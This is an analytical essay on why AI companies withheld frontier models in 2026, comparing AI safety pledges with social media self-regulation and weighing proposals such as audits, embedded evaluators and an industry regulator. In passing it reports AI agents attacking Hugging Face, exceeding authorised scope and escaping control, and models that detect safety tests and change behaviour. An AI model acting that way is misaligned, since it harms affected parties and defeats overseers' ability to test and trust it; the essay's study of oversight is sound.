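One explanation is that the safety frameworks worked. The direct evidence for this is weak, since Anthropic ruled it out for Mythos Preview and presented its November steps as voluntary. The frameworks may still have helped indirectly, because companies that had spent years writing thresholds also had the tests and staff to notice that a model was dangerous. That would be a reason to have a framework, but it would not show that anyone can rely on its promises.

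Legal exposure is a more plausible explanation for the companies' decisions in the autumn than in the spring. OpenAI's September pause came while California was investigating it, and Anthropic announced its delay two weeks after the state sued OpenAI. A company that expects to defend its testing in court has good reason to want a pause it can cite. But Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview three months before the attack on Hugging Face, when it faced at most $1 million per violation under the new California law.

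Staff also pressed for restraint. Around the time of the August pause, Axios listed four departures from OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) relays a report that many employees at both companies believed their strongest internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei has long relied on this kind of pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect, but there is much less public evidence of customers asking for a pause.

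Holding back can also make business sense. A model that finds flaws in every major browser could be used to attack the company's own customers, and a public disaster would cost far more than nine weeks of sales. An agent that exceeds its authorised scope is defective as well as dangerous, and few firms would want to give it their passwords. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, so it had security work to do regardless of its principles. Pauses are also politically useful. Grande (2026), in Law360, notes that both companies cited theirs when they renewed their calls for tighter rules on 30 November.

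The public record isn't enough to tell these motives apart, and several were probably at work each time. Mythos Preview is the hardest case to explain cynically, because Anthropic acted before the lawsuits and the escapes, though it also gained praise and influential partners. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the weakest evidence of self-restraint, since a careful company with no interest in AI safety might have done the same. Internal documents could settle some of this. Clearer evidence of self-restraint would be a company obeying a written rule when its managers wanted to release the model and nobody outside was pressing them to stop.

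### The call for compulsory limits

Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop it first, and wants the law to slow it down instead. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he welcomed the White House accord but warned that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. He set out five principles for a federal law, some of which Anthropic already follows.

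| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally | Has begun to assess both |
| Testing and audits | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders | Uses outside testers that it chooses |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's | Has begun, with access that critics call incomplete |
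| Limits on AI improving AI | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model helps to build others | A trial wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | Power to block training or use when abilities outrun safeguards | Delays that it sets and ends itself |

Anthropic's self-imposed wait is about a quarter of the shortest wait it wants for all companies. This fits Amodei's argument, because a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its lead. It also shows how little safety he expects from any company acting alone.

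OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar argument the same day. They wanted "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence surpasses people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before a company passes each new threshold of ability. Shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, but Altman and Brockman did not say who should enforce them. They proposed basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity. A company might evade such a threshold through later training that improves a model but barely changes its perplexity, which is presumably why OpenAI would also use other evaluations.

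The year's events partly support the claim that restraint does not last. Most of the pauses were short, and the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement. But restraint also spread. Anthropic and OpenAI paused within weeks of each other in August, and Altman matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of tests and audits, but the makers of many small custom models cannot. In August he had said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a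 ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large firms. A law could spare most small firms by applying only above a certain size, as California's does, but a challenger approaching the frontier would still have to pay those costs. VandeHei and Allen add that small models also carry risks, especially if people can download and modify them, so an exemption could leave some of those risks unregulated.

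The objection is weaker against limits on pace. A leader that must wait 60 to 90 days before using its best model gives rivals time to catch up, so a company that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for the delay. Amodei also asked that compliance with the new law not shield companies from liability for harm, and that states remain free to pass stricter rules. A firm seeking protection would normally want the opposite. However, he also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not they improved safety.

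## What the social media and AI cases share and where they differ

Anthropic and OpenAI held back models in 2026 although no text clearly required it, while Apple was held in contempt for the rules it wrote in response to a court order. Loose wording alone cannot explain both outcomes. The nine cases also differ in who decided what the words meant and who could check the company's own account.

### The nine cases side by side

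The last column of the table gives the time from the start of the duty until an outside authority forced a change, or the position in early December 2026 if none had.

| Case | Wording | Who interpreted it | Who checked | Sanction | Methods | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2012 order | Mixed | Facebook, then the FTC | An assessor Facebook hired | Civil penalties; $5 billion paid | Form-only check, plus plain breaches | Almost seven years |
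| EU disinformation code | Open | Each signatory | Signatories; outside auditors since 2025 | Expulsion; indirect legal pressure since 2025 | Choosing the reading, opting out, dependence on rivals | Nearly seven years to the first audit duty |
| Apple's links and European consent rules | Precise in the US order, open in EU law | Courts and regulators | Epic, judges, regulators | Contempt; fines of up to €500 million | Choosing the reading, form-only check | One to almost eight years |
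| 2023 White House pledges | Open | Each company | Nobody official; academics later | None | Narrowing the scope, choosing the reading | None in over three years |
| Safety frameworks | Mixed | Each company | The company; academics comparing versions | None before 2026 | Narrowing, rewriting, silent change, dependence on rivals | None |
| EU code for AI models | Mostly open | The company, then the AI Office | The company, some outside evaluators, the AI Office | Fines for breaking the Act, not the code | Opting out | First formal requests after 13 months; no finding |
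| California's law and suit | As open as the company chose; consumer law is open | The company, then a court | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation, or $2,500 under consumer law | Choosing the reading, according to critics | Lawsuit four months after the attack; no ruling |
| 2026 White House accord | Very open | Each company | An auditor the company hires | None | None on record yet | First deadlines on 31 December |
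| Models withheld in 2026 | Mostly no written duty | The company | Some embedded evaluators since autumn | None | None clearly | Does not apply |

The entries for wording are simplified, because most of the nine cases mix rules and principles. The EU's code for AI models, for instance, gives companies two days to report some incidents but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems"*, called it a misconception that complex regulatory systems can fairly be described as either rules-based or principles-based. The entries under "methods" record conduct that fits a description and do not imply bad faith.

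### Does loose wording cause evasion?

The claim that flexibility lets firms evade their commitments has three premises: that companies neglected loose promises because they were loose, that they behaved better under precise ones, and that nobody can hold an unwilling company to an open standard.

The 2023 White House pledges seem to support the first premise, since they were vague and the companies earned only about half the available points. But the vaguest pledges did not get the lowest scores. Wang and colleagues found that companies scored lowest on the fairly specific pledge to protect model weights, and much higher on the vague one about research into societal risks. Secrecy about security explains part of this gap, but the gap also suggests that loose wording may inflate a company's score as much as it worsens its conduct.

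Companies also ignored some clear promises. The signatories of the first disinformation code never arranged the independent review they had promised. They didn't need to reinterpret the promise to avoid keeping it, because nobody outside the group could enforce it.

The premise about precise wording holds up less well. The American court order against Apple named buttons, and Apple designed buttons that did not look like buttons. A longer order might also have stopped Apple's commission on links, but only if the judge had foreseen that commission. Detail also has limits. *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, a law review article, argues that past a certain point, extra complexity makes legal requirements less certain.

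Accounting research also casts doubt on the value of precise standards. In the two experiments reported in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, chief financial officers reported less aggressively under a less precise standard than under a more precise one. A strong audit committee restrained them only when the standard was precise. Financial officers have to guess how an outsider will read a standard, because auditors, securities regulators and courts can reject their judgement. An AI company interpreting its own framework faces no such check, so the experiments don't show that vague promises would make it careful.

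Open-ended standards can bind an unwilling firm, contrary to the remaining premise. Courts and regulators have relied on terms no more precise than "adequate safeguards". An American judge struck down Apple's ban on steering users to other ways to pay as "unfair". The EU's Court of Justice rejected Meta's claim to a "legitimate interest" in personal data. The FTC built its first case against Facebook on the word "deceptive".

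### The wording or the interpreter

In each of those three disputes, someone other than the company had authority to say what the words meant. This separates the enforced cases from the others much better than precise wording does. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reached a similar view after rating six ways of governing AI against six criteria from political theory. Voluntary commitments by the leading laboratories did worst, failing on four criteria. Rost attributes this to the laboratories designing the standards, running the tests and interpreting the results themselves, so publishing more information helps little without an overseer to use it. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, no outside body could object or demand a justification. By contrast, American regulation of AI in medical devices rated "strong" on accountability, since the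 Food and Drug Administration can recall a product or withdraw its authorisation.

The general point about interpreters holds even though Rost made all the ratings alone and the paper treats California's SB 53 mainly as a reporting law. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

An outside interpreter with authority is not enough, though. The FTC had that role for Facebook from 2012, but it took almost seven years to reach a penalty because it could not reliably see what was happening inside the company. The British accounting panel that McBarnet studied was too timid to use its broadest power.

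The best evidence on the value of monitoring comes from factories. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through on promises to regulate themselves when they and their competitors were under heavy regulatory surveillance. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, a short article about the research, reports Short's view that activists can supply "another set of eyeballs". The Midas Project did roughly this when it compared OpenAI's framework with the company's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, though activists can only monitor what a company publishes.

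Wording still affects how long enforcement takes and what it costs. The French rule on cookie banners, which an inspector could check by counting clicks, brought change much sooner than the dispute over whether Meta could lawfully use people's data for advertising. In the economic model of accounting in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2021), judging each project by its own circumstances gives investors more relevant information than applying one benchmark to all, but it is harder to enforce, and low penalties weaken the case for it. Penalties for breaking most AI promises are close to zero, so a checkable number may be more useful there than a well-chosen principle.

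One kind of flexibility, the freedom to change or leave a commitment, explains a good deal of evasion and has little to do with vagueness. xAI deleted the specific hacking thresholds in its draft framework. Google withdrew from fact-checking commitments that had detailed reporting requirements. Apple would presumably have liked to rewrite its injunction, but it could not. The original claim is largely right if "flexible" means that the company controls the text, but mostly wrong if it means that the wording is open.

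The nine cases cannot fully settle whether outside interpreters are what makes enforcement work, because outside interpretation usually comes with penalties and the power to demand documents, and any of the three might explain the results. For example, Epic won partly because the judge made Apple hand over its files.

Anthropic may eventually provide a clearer test, because it has promised restraint both in its own policy and under the EU code. The AI Office can question Anthropic's reading of the code, but nobody has similar authority over the whole of its policy. If the AI Office ever rules on Anthropic's reading, we could learn more about how much the interpreter matters by comparing the two commitments than from the rest of the table.

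### What the two eras have in common

Companies in both eras made promises while governments were considering rules. Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie (2021) recommended this in *Social Media Companies Should Self-Regulate. Now*, arguing from the history of television, films and video games that self-regulation could benefit society and "keep government regulators at bay". Turner Lee (2024) describes in *Can social media companies engage in self-regulation?* how the film, music and games industries gave in to demands to protect children by agreeing on labels and ratings. The AI pledges of 2023 came with talk of binding rules to follow, and six companies signed the 2026 accord while California and the FTC were investigating the industry.

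Firms may be less likely to keep promises they made under pressure. Short and Toffel found that plants followed through more often when they had adopted self-regulation without an explicit threat of sanctions. The finding applies only loosely here, because a factory facing a fine is in a different position from an industry facing proposed legislation.

Companies have also tended to pay the firms that check them. Facebook paid PwC to assess it, and the 2026 accord leaves each signatory to hire its own auditor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the same problem about the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to embed. He says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth as much for the same work will eventually apply to join the company, while those paid a similar amount will depend on the company's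 own backers. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

Karpf's prediction about pay is speculative, since he wrote before the evaluators had started work. It is harder to answer his objection that bank supervisors, whom Amodei had cited as a precedent, sit inside banks because the government requires it. Amodei has since asked for a law requiring embedded evaluators, which partly concedes the point.

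The social media and AI cases are most alike in that firms revised or dropped promises when they became hard to keep. Google dropped its fact-checking commitments months before auditors would have examined them, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to meet it. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise or drop its proposals for slowing down once they get in its way. So far, the company's November delay is evidence against his prediction. The blogger thezvi is more accurate in writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and at other times does not.

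The two cases also share some companies. Meta, Google and Microsoft signed both the disinformation code and the 2023 pledges, so part of their record on voluntary commitments predates the AI pledges. That record could help predict whether they will keep those pledges, judging by a second study of industrial plants. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that plants which committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, but only if their past compliance record was clean. Regulators reduced their scrutiny of self-policing plants on average. If the same happened with AI, a company with a bad record could get lighter supervision for a promise it was unlikely to keep.

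### What is new in the AI era

Facebook's orders never said how much data collection was too much. AI safety frameworks, by contrast, name dangerous abilities before any model has them, so critics can check a company's release against its own framework. Companies can still delete a threshold, but Zhu could count the deletions only because companies had published the thresholds.

Executives in both industries have called for new rules, but the AI proposals are more specific, and one of them would slow a leading developer's own research. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, going beyond the president's executive order. Axios expected the proposals to bring new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*,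 2026). Zuckerberg called for new internet rules in a newspaper article in March 2019, a few months before Facebook settled with the FTC. Such requests carry little risk for a company until a legislature is about to pass a law.

AI commitments have also gained legal force faster than social media ones. The disinformation code took six years and nine months to gain its status under the Digital Services Act. Anthropic published the first AI safety framework in September 2023, and California required large developers to follow their own frameworks from January 2026, a little over two years later.

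Legal action also came sooner in the AI case. California sued OpenAI four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, while the FTC brought its second case against Facebook 16 months after the press exposed Cambridge Analytica. The difference is partly luck, because Hugging Face is a technology company that noticed the intrusion and announced it within days, whereas the people who lost data to a quiz app had no way of finding out. No court has ruled on California's lawsuit, so it has not corrected anything yet.

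AI promises are harder to check because a model may behave better when it is being tested. Facebook's software did not do this when PwC examined it. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety evaluations with close to 80 percent accuracy and adjusted their behaviour. An honest evaluator with full access could therefore approve a model that acts differently in use, which makes outside interpreters less useful.

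### The case against the analogy

Griffin warned in 2023 that history was "about to start rhyming", and many writers have since agreed. Digital Citizens Alliance, an advocacy group, describes AI companies in *When Move Fast and Break Things Breaks People* as using the social media industry's playbook, in which meaningful change came only after public outcry, advertiser boycotts or tragedy. This fairly describes Facebook, but it does not fit Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview in April 2026, before any of the summer's attacks. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* goes further, saying its complaint about accountability would still hold if "AI" were replaced with "social media", "quantum computing" or "biotech". Even if that is true of all four industries, it gives no particular reason to expect AI companies to repeat Facebook's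 history.

The harms differ. Facebook's broken promises affected tens of millions of people a little at a time, and regulators could punish the company afterwards and order it to change. Safety frameworks mainly address rare disasters, for which a penalty seven years later would be of little use. AI incidents so far have been more ordinary, with identifiable victims who can complain and sue, which makes enforcement easier than for either privacy breaches or hypothetical catastrophes.

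The business models differ too. According to Chopra, access to friends' data helped Facebook attract developers, so keeping its promise meant giving up something it was selling. Customers of an AI company want agents that stay within their instructions, so safety work partly improves the product. AI companies mostly gain time by breaking a promise, which can still be very valuable in a close race. Since November, Anthropic has also had public shareholders, who invested $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

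The analogy works better for chatbots that the public uses. Associated Press reports that at least eight states sued OpenAI before California did, claiming that ChatGPT harms children, encourages paranoia and gives dangerous medical advice. Those claims closely resemble the allegations Meta settled in August, that its product keeps young people engaged and that it misled the public about the risks. Lawyers can apply much of the social media experience to these cases, but less of it to the question of how to test an unreleased model.

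The AI record is also short, beginning in July 2023, and outsiders have watched the companies unusually closely. Academics scored the first pledges within two years, and a panel of experts now grades the companies. If Short and Toffel are right that surveillance makes firms keep their word, the companies may be behaving better now than they will when attention moves elsewhere. Close attention also turns up small evasions that nobody would have noticed at a social media company in 2013. The first effect makes the AI record look better and the second makes it look worse, and three years of evidence is not enough to tell which is larger.

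### Evasions that nobody caught

The table includes only evasions that somebody caught. Journalists exposed Cambridge Analytica, a judge forced Apple to hand over its files, and Hugging Face told OpenAI what its agents had done. Silent revision appears only in the row on safety frameworks, probably because Zhu compared the old and new versions line by line. Similar comparisons of social media companies' policies might well have found silent revisions too.

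Promises that companies kept quietly are also missing, since a kept promise seldom produces a lawsuit or a news story. The nine cases therefore cannot show how often companies evade. Surveys that start from a list of companies are better for that. In Nouwens and colleagues' survey of British consent pop-ups, most sites fell short even though they were under binding law with regulators to interpret it, but hardly anyone was checking whether they complied.

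This slightly weakens the finding about interpreters. A scheme usually becomes known as an evasion when an authority says so, so the cases with an authority are the ones with a correction to report. The table omits schemes that got past the FTC, the Commission or a court. It also omits most of OpenAI's admitted losses of control, which the California Attorney General's Office says the company has not fully described.

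## Proposals for making commitments checkable and binding

Many evasions probably stay hidden because nobody outside the company has the evidence or is responsible for looking for it. Most proposals for enforcing AI commitments would give outsiders that evidence or make someone responsible for looking for it. Illinois and California have already passed laws of this kind, and prosecutors or shareholders could try other approaches under existing law.

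### Listing every change

The least burdensome proposal addresses companies that revise commitments without disclosing the changes. Zhu would give developers an "enumeration duty". A company that revised its safety framework would have to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthened or weakened that commitment, in a form readers could check against the text.

Zhu argues that a general description satisfies both the justification that California and Illinois require and the changelog that the EU code requires. For example, a company could write that its safeguard requirements are now "less prescriptive" without telling readers which safeguards it had removed. In Zhu's small sample, the share of changes that companies failed to identify did not fall after California's requirement took effect.

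A redline would provide most of the needed disclosure, as Anthropic's did in April 2026. But a redline marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted safeguard, and for two of the five material changes, Anthropic's did not show whether the promise had become stronger or weaker. If a company rewrote its whole framework, nearly every line of the redline could be marked, which would help readers very little. Companies should therefore also publish a labelled list of changes. Because a missing or mislabelled item would be a factual error, a regulator could prove it more easily than a weak justification.

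Under this duty, a company could still weaken anything as long as it listed the change. The duty would mainly help whoever checks the company next. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every silent change as the new baseline. Europe could start without a new law. Signatories of the code already send the AI Office each update within five business days, so officials could compare the versions themselves.

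### Outside audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The requirement starts in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each year an auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following the developer's own safety framework, and must explain any material deviation. This would make it harder for a company to choose the easiest reading of its own commitments, because after a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an independent auditor would have to report whether the company had kept them.

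The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works as intended. The White House accord uses almost the same phrase, but an Illinois auditor will check the company against a published framework, so outsiders can at least see what the company intended.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest but not the one that Facebook's assessor had. That conflict may be stronger here, because only a few companies are large enough for the law to cover, and an auditor that lost one client might lose much of its business. Latham & Watkins also expect a shortage of qualified firms, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may never have conducted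 a formal audit.

Companies also pay the firms that audit their financial accounts, but after the Enron scandal Congress created a public board to inspect those firms and made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring them. Illinois could copy both measures. It could also assign auditors itself, or share the choice, as the states did in their settlement with Meta.

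Secrecy is another weakness. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows the auditor to see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The public and the state receive a redacted report. DLA Piper (2026) found no provision explicitly giving any state body the right to the full version, so the attorney general might need a subpoena to read it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

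California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, though neither requires developers to hire one. Under *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026, reproducing the official summary), auditors who check AI systems for compliance must join a state registry by 2029. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the registry. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking one only during the audit, and it includes a general ban on relationships that would impair their independence. Unless the state reads that ban broadly, an auditor could apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

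The other law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary system in which the state designates "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. BSA, a software industry group, objected that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for these organizations. The criticism is fair, though BSA is an interested party, and the state can address it when it writes the application requirements. Those were due by the start of 2028 under a late version of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*.

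### What it would mean to pass

Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, on the version it released, for as long as it said it would, but they cannot yet certify that a model is safe.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said that tests become less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of agents, because more things can vary. Mallen was more confident that current models are not gaming their tasks to pursue some long-term goal.

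Evaluators also have too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological abilities, got four business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, although it had agreed on five with OpenAI. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, evaluators often need at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate the terms because they have all the bargaining power.

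A model's failure on a safety test is usually more informative than a pass. A model that breaks out of a secure environment has shown that it can, but one that stays inside may only have lacked time or recognised the test. A law that required companies to "pass" a safety audit would therefore turn limited evidence into a certificate, which judges might accept as proof of care, as they accepted employers' grievance procedures.

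A better law would require a company to pass an assessment of its own conduct, such as whether it ran the promised tests, and to fix any danger that evaluators found before release. A clean result would not count as permission to release. Companies would then have a reason to commission shallow tests that find nothing, so the law would also need to set minimum testing times and levels of access for evaluators. The Illinois audit fits the first part of this design because it covers compliance and internal controls, but it does not make a developer wait for a good report before releasing a model.

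### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company for months can see more than one who gets a few days of access before a launch. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in mid-September 2026 with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff were to have employee-like access. Such access could expose evasions that leave no public trace. An embedded evaluator might see managers relabel a model as a minor update to avoid tests, or learn when the company decided to narrow a threshold and which model it had in mind.

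Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. Nonprofits have a milder version of the same problem. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its free access to their products gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

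Replacing Accenture with a firm that has no other business with Anthropic would be easy. A harder problem is that evaluators may have no power to act on the faults they find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She wanted measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults, and warned that without them evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise".

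The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would make embedded evaluators compulsory, so a company could not send them away when they became inconvenient. To meet Bogen's objection, evaluators would also need a duty to report serious problems to a public authority, and protection if the company objected.

### A FINRA for AI

An industry body could employ the evaluators and set common rules for them. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026, modeled on FINRA, the private regulator of American brokerages. According to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), the leading AI companies would fund the body, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. It would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for safety and security. Companies would at first submit models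 voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, the body could make them compulsory for any model on sale in the United States. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

FINRA has powers that no AI pledge has given anyone.

| Power | FINRA | The 2026 White House accord |
|---|---|---|
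| Membership | Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must join | Six companies chose to sign |
| Examinations | Its staff inspect firms and monitor trading | Each company hires its own auditor |
| Fines | It can fine firms and individual brokers | None |
| Expulsion | An expelled firm can no longer deal with the public | None |
| Public regulator | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees its rules and discipline | None with power over the companies' duties |

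Compulsory membership would stop companies from opting out and weaken the excuse that rivals do less, because rivals would have the same duties. Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, but a statute could allow such agreements under a regulator's supervision.

In its voluntary phase, Hassabis's body would have few of these powers. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), a response to a June executive order under which developers may let the government examine models shortly before release, explains why that matters. Such a review lets the two sides exchange information, while accountability usually requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and some way to judge whether a company's conduct matches its commitments. BBB National Programs is a nonprofit that runs self-regulation programmes for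 industries such as advertising, so it has an interest in recommending more of them. Its list of requirements also leaves out compulsory membership and fines, without which a company can decline to take part.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a standards body in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. If Meta stayed out of a voluntary body, its members could do little about it.

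FINRA's record is mixed. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the firms that fund it. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine cheaper than proper compliance. The consulting firm SLCG found that FINRA labelled no brokerage "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although SLCG counted at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label.

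One reply is that a lenient regulator with inspectors is still better than no regulator, and the SEC can push it to do better. But an AI body might be more lenient than FINRA because it would have far fewer members. FINRA can expel one of its roughly 3,000 firms with a negligible loss of fees, whereas a body with six members paying equal fees would lose a sixth of its funding by expelling one.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted starting with voluntary tests as pragmatic but wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory. Dario Amodei would skip the voluntary phase. He wants a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opens, a plan that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the Federal Aviation Administration. Amodei's plan would be harder to evade, but Hassabis's has more support from an administration that does not want to license AI models. Neither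 plan would cover a model that a foreign government built for its own army.

### Anti-circumvention clauses

Firms can evade even a compulsory rule by relabelling what they release. An anti-circumvention clause like the one in the EU's Digital Markets Act could forbid AI developers from avoiding a duty by how they name, divide or stage a model's release. It would apply to a "preview" with a million users, or to a series of small updates that together produced a much stronger model.

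California and Illinois have the same narrow anti-evasion clause, a rule against splitting training into stages. Neither state's rule clearly counts the computation used to train a large model when a developer uses that model's outputs to train a smaller one. A general anti-evasion clause could close that gap and others that legislatures did not predict.

Companies would object, as Apple has, that they need to know in advance what the law forbids. An explicit anti-evasion clause would partly meet this objection by warning them that evasion counts as a violation. The injunction against Apple contained no such explicit warning. Regulators could also give binding answers to companies' questions before a release, and penalize only companies that never asked or ignored the answer. This would take time. McBarnet also found that each answer gave British companies a new rule to work around, though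 the clause would still apply to the workaround.

### Executives who sign

After Enron, Congress required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their accounts personally, and those who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. A 2019 order against Facebook applied the same idea to privacy. In Illinois the lead auditor must sign the AI audit, but no executive has to. If an executive had to certify each major release, managers could not easily claim later that they had not known about a skipped test. A company would also find it harder to satisfy a checker with documents that had no influence on the decision, because the person who made the decision would have signed them.

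Certificates can also become a formality if executives collect signatures from subordinates, who collect them from their own staff, until nobody feels responsible. Rohit Chopra's complaint about Facebook's order applies here too, because a certificate that the company followed its procedures is only as good as those procedures. An honest executive might also refuse to certify that a model is "safe", because tests can prove so little.

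Lawmakers could avoid much of this evasion by asking executives to certify facts. An executive can reasonably certify that outside testers had the final model for 20 business days, that the company told them of every earlier escape, and that it has listed each point on which it interpreted its framework. A court could check all of these claims. However, if the company still wrote its own framework, personal liability would give executives another reason to promise less.

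### Government contracts

A government that buys AI can write the developer's promises into the contract. The company could still revise the framework on its website, openly or silently, but it would need the government's consent to change the contract. It could also owe far more for breaking its promises than under the state AI laws. Under the federal False Claims Act, companies that knowingly make false claims for government money can owe damages of up to three times the government's loss. If a court treated the whole price of a $100 million contract as lost, the company could owe $300 million. Employees who know of the breach can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

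A false claims suit over a broken promise requires that the promise mattered to the government. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that when officials know of a breach and keep paying, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that depends on a model may well keep paying. The current administration has asked AI companies to police themselves, so it may not write strict terms at all. States and cities also buy AI, and some have their own false claims laws, but their contracts are smaller.

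### Share offerings

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives investors a remedy that does not depend on any official. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, the company's main disclosure document, contained a materially false statement or a misleading omission. They do not have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the executives who signed the document can also be liable unless they show they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Kahn reported in July that OpenAI was preparing to do so.

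If a company stated in its registration statement that it tested every frontier model before internal use, when it had stopped doing so a month earlier, investors could sue over that statement even though no law required the tests. Vague wording would give the company only limited protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. A company that wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" might therefore be liable if it left out its own staff's contrary findings.

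Section 11 covers only statements that were false when the registration took effect, so a company that described its policy accurately and abandoned it a year later would not be liable. Shareholders could challenge false statements made after the offering under a different rule, but they would have to prove intent or recklessness. Shareholders can recover only what they lost on the shares, so a broken safety promise that never became public, or that investors welcomed because it sped up a release, would cost the company nothing. Companies can also make their filings more accurate by warning that they may change their safety policies at any time, which makes the policies less reliable.
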